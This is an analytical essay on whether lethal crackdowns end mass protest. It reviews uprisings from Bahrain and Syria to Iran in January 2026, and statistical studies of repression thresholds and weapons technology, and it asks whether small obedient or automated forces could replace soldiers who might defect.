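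| Syria, 2011 | An army of about 220,000, of whom perhaps a third were dependable | Over 5,000 in nine months, or about 1 for every 4,000 | Civil war, and the fall of the regime in 2024 |
| Egypt, Rabaa, 2013 | No reliable count for the operation, but several hundred thousand riot police and soldiers nationally | At least 817 in one day, or about 1 for every 100,000 | The government survived |

The death figures come from an official commission of inquiry in Bahrain, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court for Libya, the United Nations for Syria and a 2014 Human Rights Watch investigation for Rabaa. The two governments that survived had killed the smallest share of their people, the opposite of what a simple threshold effect would predict. However, the figures cover very different periods, and killing usually continues after a crackdown fails, so part of the difference is a result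 of failure, not a cause.

#### Bahrain

Bahrain's royal family is Sunni, and most of the country's citizens are Shia. The security forces were almost entirely Sunni, and many of their members were recruited from abroad. Before dawn on 17 February 2011, police cleared the Pearl Roundabout in the capital, Manama, and killed four people. The raid backfired within days. The government withdrew its forces, protesters reoccupied the roundabout, and the largest marches drew more than 100,000 people in a country with fewer than 600,000 citizens.

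On 14 March, about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates arrived. The king declared a state of emergency the next day, and on 16 March more than 5,000 Bahraini personnel retook the roundabout. The foreign troops' stated task was to guard important sites, and the commission of inquiry found no evidence that they had abused protesters. But they freed the government's own units for other work and showed Bahrainis that Saudi Arabia would not let the monarchy fall, which gave officers a good reason to stay loyal.

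The police then arrested nearly 3,000 people, and employers dismissed more than 4,000. Even so, a demonstration in March 2012 again drew about 100,000 people, and clashes continued in Shia villages for years. Bahrain's rulers dispersed the protesters and stayed in power with few deaths, but demobilisation was slow and incomplete. They also had a very large force for the size of the country, with about 16 personnel per thousand inhabitants before the foreign troops arrived.

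#### Egypt

In July 2013 the Egyptian army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood. His supporters occupied two squares in Cairo for six weeks. On 14 August police cleared both camps with army support. Clearing the larger one, at Rabaa, took about twelve hours. Human Rights Watch estimated that probably more than 1,000 people died there. A few protesters had guns, and eight police officers died.

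An official inquiry found that Egypt's security forces killed at least 846 people during the 18 days of protest that brought down President Hosni Mubarak in early 2011. That is roughly the toll at Rabaa, but with the opposite result. In 2011 people of very different politics protested in cities all over the country. They overwhelmed the police on 28 January, and the army then declined to shoot on Mubarak's behalf. In 2013 the army was defending a government it had installed. Millions of Egyptians had demonstrated against Morsi, and many of them supported the crackdown, so the Brotherhood was much more isolated than the crowds of 2011 had been.

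Brotherhood supporters kept marching after Rabaa, but in shrinking numbers. The authorities arrested or charged more than 40,000 people within a year, by one count, and a new law banned protests without police permission. An armed insurgency in Sinai grew worse. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who had led the coup, became president in 2014 and won a third term in 2023. As in Andijan, a massacre emptied the square in a day, and a very large police force then kept people from returning.

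### How gunfire turned protest into war

In Libya, protests began in mid-February 2011 in Benghazi, the main city in the east. Security forces fired on demonstrators and then on funeral processions. Within days crowds were attacking the city's main barracks, and the interior minister, Abdul Fatah Younis, defected with his special forces. Much of the army in the east joined the revolt or went home, and protesters took over its weapons depots. Muammar Gaddafi had kept the regular army weak for fear of a coup, and depended on a few brigades under his sons and other loyal commanders.

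Those brigades obeyed Gaddafi in Tripoli, where gunfire and arrests cleared the streets by the end of February, and the capital stayed fairly quiet until August. The same willingness to kill led to war in Benghazi, largely because of defections. By the time his troops drove back to the city in March, they faced an armed enemy with a territory and a provisional government.

Gaddafi's forces might still have won. They had reached the edge of Benghazi when a coalition that NATO soon took over began bombing them on 19 March, with UN authorisation. Lotito judges that Gaddafi lost power only because of this intervention. Libya is therefore good evidence that shooting can turn a protest into a war, but weaker evidence that the ruler must lose it.

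Syria moved more slowly from protest to armed revolt. In March 2011 security forces killed protesters in the southern town of Daraa, and demonstrations spread to dozens of towns over the following weeks. Troops fired on funeral marches, and the new deaths led to more marches. Most conscripts were Sunni, like most of the protesters, and some deserted rather than shoot. In July officers who had deserted announced the creation of the Free Syrian Army. Residents also bought or smuggled in weapons to keep the security forces out of their neighbourhoods, and foreign governments later supplied more.

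Once the opposition took up arms, gunmen could move into a town whenever soldiers left, so the government had to keep troops in every rebellious town and use more to protect the roads between them. Joseph Holliday, an American military analyst, estimated in 2013 that Bashar al-Assad could rely on only 65,000 to 75,000 of his soldiers, or between three and four for every thousand of the country's 21 million people. His father had used about 60 per thousand against the city of Hama. The same ratio across the whole country would have required over 1.2 million soldiers. Assad needed fewer because large areas never rose, but he still had far too few to control the rebellious areas.

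He filled the gap with militiamen, who soon numbered in the tens of thousands, then with thousands of fighters from Lebanon's Hezbollah and other groups backed by Iran, and from 2015 with the Russian air force. The crackdown had begun with police firing at marchers in one town, and within two years it had become a war that the whole Syrian army could not win alone. The war killed several hundred thousand people.

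Obedient machines would have removed one of the ways protest turned into war, because a machine does not desert and take its weapon to the other side. They would not have stopped residents from arming themselves or foreign governments from supplying them, and the state would have had just as many towns to hold.

### The end of the optimism that followed 1989

Slantchev and Matush describe how the revolutions in Eastern Europe gave mass protest "almost mystical powers". It seemed that enough organised people could defeat even the most dictatorial government. The overthrow of Slobodan Milosevic in Serbia in 2000, and then of governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan, strengthened this belief. Activists from one country trained those in the next, often using Gene Sharp's ideas, and many writers thought they had found a method for defeating such governments.

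Way was already sceptical of the method in 2008. The opposition in Belarus had followed it closely in 2006, with a single candidate, a youth movement, humour and a tent camp, but never came close to winning. Serbia's revolution was also less peaceful than its reputation. Police and army veterans there had formed armed groups to seize government buildings, and Zoran Djindjic, the revolution's main organiser, later said that security forces must know they "cannot resort to violence without risks". In Way's view, few people died in Serbia and Kyrgyzstan because the police and soldiers yielded so quickly, and the protesters' nonviolence had little to do with it.

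The Arab uprisings persuaded many more people. In 2016, Slantchev and Matush listed a coup in Egypt, a failed state in Libya, harsh repression in Bahrain, long strife in Yemen and civil war in Syria. Their only exception was Tunisia's "shaky democratization", but in 2021 Tunisia's president suspended parliament and began to rule by decree.

Researchers therefore turned from studying crowds to studying armies. Lotito notes that specialists on the Middle East had largely stopped studying the region's armies after 1980, when coups became rare, so the soldiers' choices in 2011 surprised them. Lotito explains those choices by doctrine, the rules and habits with which an army prepares for its tasks, which develop from its past dealings with the population and with foreign sponsors. Other scholars put more weight on pay, religion or professional training. Few of these researchers still thought that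 a large enough crowd could make the soldiers' choices irrelevant.

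## What the statistical studies found, 2011 to 2026

Individual uprisings cannot show how often shooting works, because anyone can pick a case that suits their side. Since 2011, several researchers have instead compared dozens of uprisings or thousands of local clashes. They found some evidence that very severe violence suppresses armed rebellion, and that modern weapons help autocrats avoid democracy. They also found many governments that shot protesters and then lost power or gave in. None of them measured how many soldiers or police the shooting required, so their work is much better evidence on whether killing works than on whether a small force could do it.

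### Armies that obeyed and leaders who fell

Croissant and colleagues studied what happens to a dictator once the army has to choose between the ruler and the protesters. They started with 79 mostly nonviolent campaigns that tried to remove an authoritarian leader or government between 1946 and 2014. They kept the 40 in which the government had already used at least moderate repression, because they assumed that dictators call in the army only after the police have failed. For each campaign, they recorded how the army first responded, whether the leader was gone within a year, and whether a transition to democracy followed within three years. They then simply counted the results.

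| Army's response | Uprisings | Leader gone within a year | Democratic transition within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repression | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Loyalty shift | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Coup | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Twelve of the 19 leaders whose armies attacked the protesters were out of power within a year. This is weaker evidence that shooting fails than it appears, because a regime can survive the loss of its leader. In Poland in 1970, after soldiers and police shot striking shipyard workers, the Communist Party replaced its leader but stayed in power until 1989.

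Only five of the 19 crackdowns led to a democratic transition within three years: Venezuela in 1958, Greece and Thailand in 1973, Mali in 1991, and Thailand in 1992. This count understates how often regimes fell, because the shah's government in Iran and Gaddafi's in Libya also fell, though no democracy replaced them. Including those two, the ruling group lost power in seven of the 19 cases. Yemen, where the vice-president took over from the president, could count either way.

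In all five uprisings that led to democracy, people inside the regime or close to it made the final move against the ruler. Parts of the Venezuelan armed forces mutinied, and Thailand's king intervened against the military leader in both Thai uprisings. In Mali, army officers arrested the president days after troops had shot demonstrators. In Greece, rival officers deposed the dictator about a week after a tank broke into the Athens Polytechnic, and their own government collapsed eight months later over a failed coup in Cyprus. More obedient riflemen would have done little to save a ruler whom a king or another general was about to remove. Threats from insiders are common. Croissant and colleagues cite a count in which coups removed a third of the autocratic leaders who fell between 1950 and 2012, while nonviolent mass protest brought down only 7%.

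Democracy followed far more often when the army abandoned the ruler than when it attacked the crowd. The army's choice probably caused only part of that difference, because generals are more likely to abandon a government that is already collapsing.

The classification also counts Romania in 1989 as a loyalty shift, although its soldiers shot protesters for days before they changed sides. If it counted as repression, 13 of the 20 leaders in that category would have fallen. The sample omits Hama and Andijan, two of the crackdowns most often cited as successes, presumably because armed men started both revolts.

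### How a threshold could arise

The threshold effect depends on the amount of violence, but a simple count of crackdowns does not distinguish a few dozen deaths from several thousand. *Repression Works (just not in moderation)* (Zhukov 2022) explains in detail why the effect might exist in an armed conflict.

Zhukov imagines a government, a rebel force and a civilian population that cares above all about staying alive. Each side punishes people who help the other, but neither hits only its enemies. Suppose three out of every four rebel shots hit a government supporter, while only one in four government shots hits a rebel supporter. The government then has to fire three times as often as the rebels to make joining them as dangerous as joining the government. In simplified form, the two sides are level when

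a × g = b × r

Here g is the amount of government violence and r the amount of rebel violence. The share of government violence that hits rebel supporters is a, and the share of rebel violence that hits government supporters is b.

As long as both sides can escalate, more government violence brings more rebel violence, and repression seems only to inflame the revolt. But at some point the rebels reach the most violence they can produce, R. The government's threshold is therefore

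g* = (b / a) × R

If the rebels can manage at most 20 attacks a month, the threshold in this example is 60. Above that threshold, supporting the rebels becomes more dangerous than supporting the government, even for people who hate the government and know that it has killed more innocents. The rebels cannot replace their losses, and the revolt shrinks. Governments also have a maximum level of violence, which depends on their resources, laws and scruples. If that maximum is below the threshold, any violence they use makes the revolt worse.

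This reasoning does not apply easily to protest, because it depends on a rival force that can punish people for siding with the government. Unarmed protesters have no such force. If R is zero, the threshold is also zero, and any shooting should send everyone home. That did not happen in Gwangju, Tehran or Timișoara. An unarmed movement gets its strength from strikes, numbers and its influence on soldiers, and the formula leaves these out.

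### Chechnya and 71 other countries

Zhukov tested the idea on Russia's war in Chechnya, using incident reports from the Russian human rights organisation Memorial. The reports covered 35,130 acts of government violence, from arrests to air strikes, and 9,451 acts of rebel violence between 2000 and 2012. For each district and month, Zhukov estimated how many rebel attacks would follow the next month after a given number of government operations.

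Governments do not choose targets at random, so a simple comparison could mislead. Zhukov therefore gave less weight to months in which local conditions made the level of repression easy to predict, and adjusted for lasting differences between districts. These adjustments correct only for causes that a researcher can observe or that stay constant in each district.

Zhukov fitted two kinds of curve. The smooth one predicts fewer than one rebel attack after a month without government violence, 18 after a month with 100 operations, and fewer than one after a month with 250. The other allows a sudden break, estimated at 187 operations a month, where the predicted number of attacks falls from 297 to under 20.

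No one observed the dramatic fall at 187 government operations a month. No district ever had more than 64 rebel attacks in a month, so the figure of 297 comes from extending a steep line far beyond the data. The smooth curve also fits the district figures slightly better, although the curve with a break did better when Zhukov divided the map into equal squares. An average district had 17 government operations a month, and months with more than 187 were rare, so the evidence that rebel violence falls after extreme repression rests on few observations. A quiet month could also mean that the rebels had moved to another district or gone into hiding.

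This was a large effort. A rate of 187 operations a month is about six a day in one district, and Russia kept tens of thousands of soldiers and police in a republic of roughly a million people.

To see whether Chechnya was unusual, Zhukov analysed violence by province and month in 71 countries, using four public conflict event datasets. As repression increased, opposition violence rose and then fell in 60% to 94% of countries under the smooth curve, depending on the dataset, and in 65% to 96% under the curve that allows a break. In a minority of countries, more repression always went with more opposition violence.

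It is impressive that the same shape appears in so many places, but these estimates are less thoroughly corrected for other causes than the Chechen ones. Zhukov also had to drop countries where the level of repression varied too little. As in Chechnya, extreme repression is rare, so the falling part of many curves probably depends on a few months of data.

The data mainly cover armed conflict and mix rioters and protesters with rebels. One of the four collections, the Social Conflict Analysis Database, covers strikes and demonstrations, so it is the closest to mass protest. In that database, the smooth curve rose and fell in 71% of 35 countries. But the analysis does not separate the shooting of marchers from other government violence, so nobody can use it to work out how many deaths would end a protest.

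Zhukov's results make it more plausible that enough violence can stop a revolt. They also suggest that so many crackdowns fail because most governments are unable or unwilling to use enough violence to reach the threshold.

### Information as a substitute for violence

A government can also lower the threshold by learning who its opponents are. In the example above, one government shot in four hit a rebel supporter. If better information raised that to one in two, the threshold would fall from 60 to 30. The government could frighten the rebels' supporters as much as before with half the violence, and people who stayed out of the conflict would be safer. Zhukov calls violence "a substitute for information" because a government that lacks information has to make up for it with force.

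To test this, Zhukov compared countries by how many secret police agencies they had when a conflict began. In the smooth-curve estimates, countries with an unusually high number of agencies reached the threshold at 5.7 standard deviations above their average level of repression, compared with 11.5 for the others. (A standard deviation measures how much a quantity varies.) The estimates using the curve with a break were 1.3 and 3.9. Thresholds also tended to be lower in countries that restricted political discussion. But states with many secret police agencies also tend to restrict travel and speech, so the separate effect of information is hard to estimate.

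The advantage seems to last after the fighting ends. Among regimes that survived a civil war, over 75% of those that created new secret police agencies were still in place fifty years later, compared with 47% of the rest. Zhukov argues that a government that wins through repression must keep up its surveillance and controls or risk a new revolt when another challenger appears.

This supports the small-force claim in part, because a well-informed government can kill fewer people and may need fewer soldiers to do it. But it also weakens the claim, because somebody has to collect the information. Zhukov points out that recruiting informants takes time and money, and that electronic surveillance produces more information but also more noise. The state's total workforce could stay the same or even grow while the number of gunmen falls. The people who collect information provide what Way and Levitsky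 call scope, which helped keep Andijan quiet after the massacre.

Repression can also deprive rulers of information. In 1998 the economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma", in which frightened people hide their discontent and so make the ruler less secure. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues re-examine that idea in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (2024). In Kuran's account of Eastern Europe, for example, hidden discontent made communist governments look invincible to their subjects but also kept the rulers from seeing how weak they were.

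The political scientists Grigore Pop-Eleches and Lucan Way have argued that the effect of repression also depends on censorship, since violence can turn people against a government only if they hear about it. Brian Martin, who studies backfire, similarly holds that a killing does not automatically cause outrage. Officials try to limit outrage by hiding what happened, discrediting the victims and intimidating witnesses, while the opposition has to expose the killing and organise a response.

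Andijan, where the government controlled the news, fits this argument well. So does Romania, where foreign radio stations spread reports of the killings in Timișoara. But censorship works against a government that wants to frighten the whole country, because people who never hear about a massacre won't be frightened by it.

### Better weapons and fewer democracies

In *Jumping the Gun*, the study closest to the claim about machines, Hariri and Wingender (2023) asked whether modern weapons help autocrats prevent democracy. They recorded when every independent country between 1820 and 2010 adopted each of 29 weapon technologies, including muskets, machine guns, artillery, tanks, aircraft and combat helicopters. They combined these into a single score for each country and year, and compared the score with later transitions to democracy.

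A simple correlation would be hard to interpret, because an autocrat who fears a revolt may buy more weapons. Hariri and Wingender therefore predicted each country's weapons from what other countries had adopted, giving more weight to those nearby. Such a predictor, which economists call an instrument, is valid only if nearby countries' weapons affect a country's chance of democracy only through that country's own weapons.

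*Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*, the University of Copenhagen's summary of the study, reports that the yearly chance of a democratic transition is about 1.3 percentage points lower in the autocracies with the most advanced arms than in those with the least advanced. This gap adds up over time. If better weapons cut an autocracy's yearly chance of a transition from 2.6% to 1.3% (invented figures), its chance of becoming democratic within twenty years would fall from about 41% to 23%.

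Hariri and Wingender found in *The Perils of Modern Arms* that resistance to an autocratic government made democracy significantly more likely only in countries where weapons had not outpaced economic development. Their explanation is that modern arms allow "a small loyal force" to hold off large numbers of unarmed protesters.

That is very nearly the claim in dispute, but the data cannot show whether a small force would be enough. Hariri and Wingender (2025) explain in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* that they recorded only whether a state had a weapon, because sources from before the twentieth century rarely give quantities. A dictator with one helicopter gets the same score for helicopters as a dictator with five hundred. The scores also do not show whether a government ever used its weapons on a crowd.

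Some of the effect of better weapons on democracy may have nothing to do with protest. Hariri and Wingender also argue that modern weapons made mass armies unnecessary, so rulers had less reason to offer people the vote in return for conscripts and the taxes to pay for them. The study measures only transitions to democracy, so it does not count cases like Iran in 1979, where a well-armed autocracy fell and another replaced it.

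Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, checked the results for the Institute for Replication. They reproduced the main findings from the original data and code, then tried to break them:

- They gave older technologies less weight, in case obsolete weapons were distorting the score. The estimates stayed about the same size, but some became less statistically significant.
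- They left out one country, one decade or one region at a time. No single one was responsible for the result.
- They shuffled the instrument at random 1,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce relationships as strong as those in the original data. The result made it less clear that the instrument is unrelated to income, trade and war. If it is related to them, nearby countries' weapons might be linked to democracy by a route other than a country's own arsenal. Sen and colleagues add that limited computing power forced them to use a simplified version of this test.

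The main finding held up well, although some doubt remains about whether weapons caused all of the difference. The study ended in 2010 and did not cover armed drones. The 2025 data include them, and the version in *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) covers 31 technologies. Researchers could use these data to repeat the analysis with drones, but most states with armed drones acquired them too recently for the results to show much about a slow process like democratisation.

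### Bolivia, where shooting often failed

In Bolivia, governments that killed protesters gave in more often than they prevailed. Bjork-James (2024), in *When Does Lethal Repression Fail?*, examined whether backfire depends on protesters remaining nonviolent, as Gene Sharp and many later scholars had argued. Bjork-James selected the 48 events with at least three deaths from a nearly complete record of deaths in Bolivian political conflict between 1982 and 2021. He used press reports and academic studies to judge whether the protesters had won their demands, then looked for conditions that distinguished successes from failures.

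State forces killed people in only 28 of the 48 events. Protesters won in 13 of these, partly won in one and lost in ten. Bjork-James did not treat the other four as decisive. The success rate of 57% to 58% covers only the decisive cases. If the partial win counts as a success, protesters succeeded in half of all 28 events.

Whether protesters had killed anyone made almost no difference to their success, since they won about as often when members of the security forces had died as when none had. Bjork-James concludes that persistence mattered more than nonviolence. When a government sends soldiers to clear a road, it stakes its reputation on keeping the road clear, and if the protesters return the next morning, everyone can see that it has failed.

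The best-known example is the "Gas War" of September and October 2003, a revolt against plans to privatise natural gas. Security forces killed at least 59 people, but protesters kept rebuilding and extending their road blockades. The vice-president distanced himself from the government, and more than 1,500 people joined a hunger strike to demand that President Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada resign. He fled the country on 17 October.

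The Bolivian state won both times it raided small armed groups, and it also won when the country had split into two mobilised political camps. In November 2019, security forces killed ten supporters of the ousted president Evo Morales at Sacaba and eleven at Senkata, and the campaign for his return collapsed. Bjork-James suggests that in such conflicts a massacre may not arouse enough outrage to backfire. The 2013 massacre at Rabaa in Cairo fits this explanation. However, Bjork-James drew the idea from the Bolivian events, only three of which were clear government victories of this kind, so it needs testing on other countries.

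The Bolivian evidence may apply only weakly to dictatorships. Every Bolivian president in the period had either won an election or faced one soon. Politicians of all parties had rejected massacre as a way of governing because the military governments of 1964 to 1982 had practised it. Many protesters wanted limited concessions, such as better pensions or the right to grow coca, which a government could grant and still stay in office.

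The killing was also on a smaller scale than in most famous massacres. The 53 civilian deaths of October 2003, most of them in La Paz and El Alto, came to roughly one for every 27,000 inhabitants of the two cities, about a sixth of the rate in Gwangju. Someone who believes in the threshold effect could therefore argue that no Bolivian government came near the threshold. Within Bolivia, however, the events that protesters won had more deaths on average (13) than those they lost (about eight). This may be partly because protests that survive a first shooting last longer and have more deaths.

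An earlier study by Ronald Francisco, which Bjork-James cites, found that after 31 massacres of protesters in undemocratic countries, even more people joined the protests that followed, but further repression could still deter them. If that pattern is general, a single massacre is usually not enough to end a protest, and the government has to be able to strike again when the crowd returns.

### The protests that never happened

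All these comparisons suffer from selection bias, because governments choose when to shoot. If they shoot mainly when they expect the soldiers to obey and the crowd to run, shooting will look more effective than it would be for a typical government, and if they shoot mainly as a last resort, it will look less effective.

In *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings*, Perkoski and Chenoweth (2018) studied 308 violent and nonviolent campaigns up to 2013 to find out when governments carry out mass killings, which they define as the intentional killing of at least 1,000 civilians. Mass killings occurred in 43% of all the campaigns, 68% of the violent ones and 23% of the nonviolent ones. They report that scholars commonly see mass killing as a last resort for rulers who have the means and face an immediate threat to their survival.

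Their results are therefore evidence about when governments kill, not about whether killing works. Comparing the survival of governments that killed with those that did not would mean comparing rulers in serious danger with safer ones. The definition also excludes many important crackdowns, including Gwangju if the official death toll is correct.

Perkoski and Chenoweth suggest that the risk of defection deters some leaders from ordering a massacre. Machines that cannot defect would weaken that deterrent. Massacres might then become more common even if they were no more likely to succeed.

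People also choose when to protest, and the bias this creates is harder to correct. Suppose 100 dictatorships have equally ruthless and obedient police. In 95 of them, people know what the police would do and stay at home. In the other five, the opposition wrongly expects the police to hesitate, and a protest begins. When the police shoot, two of the protests collapse and three grow until the government falls. A researcher who studied only uprisings would find that shooting had failed three times out of five, although fear of the police had helped to keep 97 of the 100 governments in power.

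*Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships* argues that people are less likely to start a major nonviolent uprising where the security forces are personally loyal to the ruler, and that such forces are more likely to repress the protests that do occur. If so, any list of uprisings under-represents the governments best able to shoot protesters.

Croissant and colleagues study only campaigns that the police had already failed to stop, and Bjork-James only protests in which people had already died, so both samples leave out cases where intimidation worked. Hariri and Wingender avoid much of this problem by including autocracies in years when nobody protested. Their result is therefore better evidence about how regimes survive, but it cannot show whether the weapons killed protesters or kept people at home. Some years without protest may also have had little to do with fear,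 since some governments are popular and some oppositions are badly organised.

### What nobody measured

None of these studies measures the size of the force that a government used.

| Study | Measure of force | Measure of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Croissant and colleagues | Whether the army used large-scale violence | Leader's exit and transition to democracy |
| Zhukov | Number of government operations in a month | Opposition violence in the next month |
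| Hariri and Wingender | Types of weapon a state had | Transition to democracy |
| Bjork-James | Deaths | Whether protesters won their demands |
| Perkoski and Chenoweth | Whether the government killed at least 1,000 civilians | None; they studied the causes of killing |

These measures would be the same for a government that killed 100 people with 500 soldiers and one that killed 100 people with 50,000. The claim about small automated forces depends on that difference. Gurr included the size of the security forces when he compared countries in the 1960s, but he did not count the troops at particular protests. Modern researchers would struggle to count them, because governments often hide the numbers, as Uzbekistan's did after Andijan.

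The closest to evidence on how many soldiers a state needs comes from Hariri and Wingender, who found that, at the same level of military spending, countries with more advanced arms had fewer military personnel. They concluded that arms technology saves labour. But their finding concerns whole armies, which governments maintain largely for foreign wars, and a state might have fewer soldiers simply because tanks and aircraft cost so much. Economists have also built models in which a government needs a certain number of soldiers to suppress a revolt, and better weapons would reduce that number. These models assume that weapons can replace soldiers in this work and do not test whether they can.

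Bjork-James does give the numbers for one clash, which falls outside the main sample because only one person died. In July 2003 residents of Santa Rosa del Sara, a Bolivian town of 4,000 people, blocked a highway and shut a gas pipeline. The government sent 130 police officers and 220 soldiers, or about 88 for every thousand inhabitants, a higher ratio than at Hama. The police and soldiers seized the pipeline valve, but about 1,500 residents confronted them with sticks and stones. The troops used tear gas and live ammunition for three hours and shot one protester dead. The crowd then took back the valve, and the next day the regional government agreed to pay for road improvements. Nobody can know whether a smaller force that killed more people would have held the valve or drawn the rest of the region into the protest.

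## Uprisings met with gunfire, 2019 to 2026

Iran's security forces killed thousands of protesters in January 2026, most of them within two days, and a week later observers could find almost no protest in the country. This is the strongest recent evidence that a government can clear a whole country's streets by killing on a large scale, although Iran had a very large security apparatus to do it with. Three other Asian governments had shot protesters in the previous five years and fared worse. Myanmar's protests became a civil war, and the prime ministers of Bangladesh and Nepal lost power, Nepal's one day after the first deaths.

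### Myanmar: the protesters found weapons

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi on 1 February 2021. Hundreds of thousands of people marched, and doctors, teachers, railway workers and bank staff went on strike. The security forces shot a few protesters in February and far more in March. On 27 March, the army's annual holiday, they killed more than 100 people. By mid-April the Assistance Association for Political Prisoners, a Burmese monitoring group, had counted about 700 deaths, or one for every 77,000 inhabitants.

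The shooting dispersed the crowds. By late spring, most protests in the big cities were small marches that broke up within minutes. Several thousand soldiers and police deserted over the next year or so, but they left alone or in small groups, and the army as a whole kept obeying orders.

The generals failed to demobilise their opponents. Many public employees stayed on strike, and thousands of young people went to border regions that ethnic armed groups had held for decades, where they got training and guns. Villagers in the central plains started fighting with homemade rifles. In September 2021 the ousted politicians declared war on the army, which now had to hold many towns and the roads between them, as Assad's army had in Syria. Ye Myo Hein, a Burmese researcher, estimated in 2023 that the army had about 150,000 personnel, at most half the number outsiders had assumed and fewer than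 three for every thousand inhabitants. The army lost large areas from late 2023, but it still held the capital and the biggest cities five years after the coup.

More obedient soldiers would probably not have prevented this war, because people took up arms in response to soldiers who were already obeying orders. Unlike most protesters, these protesters also had somewhere to go and somebody to arm them.

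### Bangladesh: the army stopped enforcing the curfew

In July 2024, students in Bangladesh protested against a rule that reserved 30% of government jobs for the descendants of veterans of the 1971 war of independence. Police and supporters of the ruling party attacked them, and the first protesters died on 16 July. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina's government cut off the internet on 18 July, then imposed a curfew and sent in the army. The streets grew calmer for about a week. But police were arresting thousands of people, and anger over the killings brought back larger crowds, who now wanted Hasina to resign.

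The UN human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died between 1 July and 15 August, most of them shot by the security forces. That is about one in 120,000 inhabitants. The period includes the ten days after Hasina fled, when crowds killed police officers and members of her party.

The army's commanders decided the outcome. On 3 August younger officers told the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, that they objected to shooting civilians. About 90 people died in clashes the next day. That night the generals agreed that soldiers would not fire on people to enforce the curfew. On 5 August vast crowds walked into the centre of Dhaka, the capital, and Hasina left for India by helicopter. The general was related to Hasina by marriage and had been in the job for only six weeks, so appointing a trusted man had not been enough to secure the army's support.

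Police in Dhaka were still killing protesters on the day Hasina fled. The government had people willing to shoot, but it could not hold the capital without the army.

### Nepal: the government gave way in a day

On 8 September 2025 thousands of young people marched on Nepal's parliament in Kathmandu to protest against corruption and a ban on 26 social media platforms. Police fired on them, and 19 people died that day, or one for every 1.6 million people in the country. The government lifted the ban overnight. The next day crowds ignored a curfew and burned the parliament, the supreme court and the homes of leading politicians. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned that afternoon. More than 70 people died in those two days and the unrest that followed, including people trapped in burning buildings and three police officers.

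The police could not protect the government's buildings, and the politicians gave up before the army had to decide whether to shoot. The army took control of the streets only that evening, and by several accounts its chief had advised Oli to resign. Nepal was also a democracy, so Oli could expect to lose office without losing his life or his party. The case is an example of light, hesitant repression that enraged people, and is weak evidence about what a ruthless government could do.

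### Iran's crackdown of November 2019

Iran had already suppressed one nationwide protest by killing people during an internet shutdown. In November 2019 the government raised petrol prices overnight, and people protested in about a hundred towns and cities. Amnesty International's *What Happened at the Protests in Iran?* (2026) reports that security forces killed hundreds of protesters and bystanders in five days while the internet was almost completely cut off. Amnesty has confirmed more than 300 of these deaths. Reuters, citing interior ministry officials, reported about 1,500 deaths.

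The streets were quiet within about a week, but crowds came out again in January 2020 after the armed forces shot down an airliner and lied about it. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old woman, died in the custody of the police who enforce the dress code. A nationwide uprising followed, less than three years after the killings of 2019. It lasted for months, and 537 people died, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Iran*, an analysis by an international alliance of civil society groups.

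### Protest grew despite the first deaths

The next uprising began on 28 December 2025, when shopkeepers in Tehran's Grand Bazaar closed their shops because the currency had collapsed. Inflation was nearly 50%, and the government had just cut subsidies for fuel and imports. Students and workers joined the shopkeepers, and within days crowds were calling for the end of the Islamic Republic.

The UK Home Office's *Iran* (2026), a bulletin for asylum cases, collects daily counts by two American research groups, the Institute for the Study of War and the Critical Threats Project. They recorded 31 protests on 31 December, 56 on 1 January and 70 on 2 January. At first, most were in small and medium-sized towns. By 8 January people were protesting in all 31 provinces. HRANA, a US-registered news agency run by Iranian human rights activists, eventually counted 656 gatherings in 201 cities.

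The government was conciliatory at first. President Masoud Pezeshkian called for talks, and officials offered a subsidy worth about seven dollars a month. On 3 January the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that rioters must be "put in their place". By then the security forces were already killing people. The Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) cites a count of at least 28 deaths in eight provinces between 31 December and 3 January. Some of the funerals turned into protests. Another 13 protesters died on 7 January, the deadliest day until then, and the next day's crowds were the largest of the uprising.

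For eleven days, then, Iran looked much like Bangladesh, with scattered killing and growing crowds.

The size of those crowds is unclear. The Human Rights Council's mission refers to millions of people on the streets, but the American groups' update of 9 January lists only 20 protests with more than 1,000 participants, and the groups warned that they were probably missing many. The "3.5% rule", which Chenoweth treats as a tendency, would require about 3.2 million protesters in a country of 92 million, and it is not known whether Iran's protests reached that number.

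### The shutdown and the killings of 8 and 9 January

On 8 January the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines nationwide. It also jammed Starlink, a satellite internet service that some Iranians used illegally. The Human Rights Council's mission reports that the killing escalated sharply soon afterwards. In 2019 the shutdown came after the protests had spread, but this time it coincided with the crackdown, as Doostdar (2026) points out in *100 days on*, an analysis for Iran International, a London-based channel critical of the government.

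Doostdar calls what followed a "compression of violence". The deaths of 2019 and 2022 were spread over days or weeks, but a large share of those in January 2026 came within about 48 hours. On 9 January the National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to end the protests "without any restraint". The forces had already killed people on a large scale the night before. One Tehran hospital reportedly received more than 200 injured people in one hour on the evening of 8 January.

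In some cities, people kept protesting after the shooting began. In Tehran, large crowds came out again on the night of 9 January. In Khomeini Shahr, a city in Isfahan province, people gathered on three consecutive days even though security forces had fired live rounds on the first two, according to a witness quoted in Iran Human Rights' *Widespread Killing of Protesters in Isfahan* (2026). On the third day, the crowd decided to stay away from the governor's office, where people had died, but plainclothes agents attacked them at their meeting place.

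Much of the violence was indiscriminate. Witnesses told Iran Human Rights, a monitoring group based in Norway, that security forces shot passers-by, shopkeepers and people watching from rooftops. An activist interviewed in *Iran protest victim* (Chaharmahaliyan, 2026) said others were shot on their way home from a party or outside their own businesses. Indiscriminate shooting could still deter people, because those who stayed indoors were much safer than those outside, whatever they thought of the government. From 9 January armed patrols also enforced night-time curfews, so everyone knew they had to stay indoors at night to stay alive.

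### How many people died

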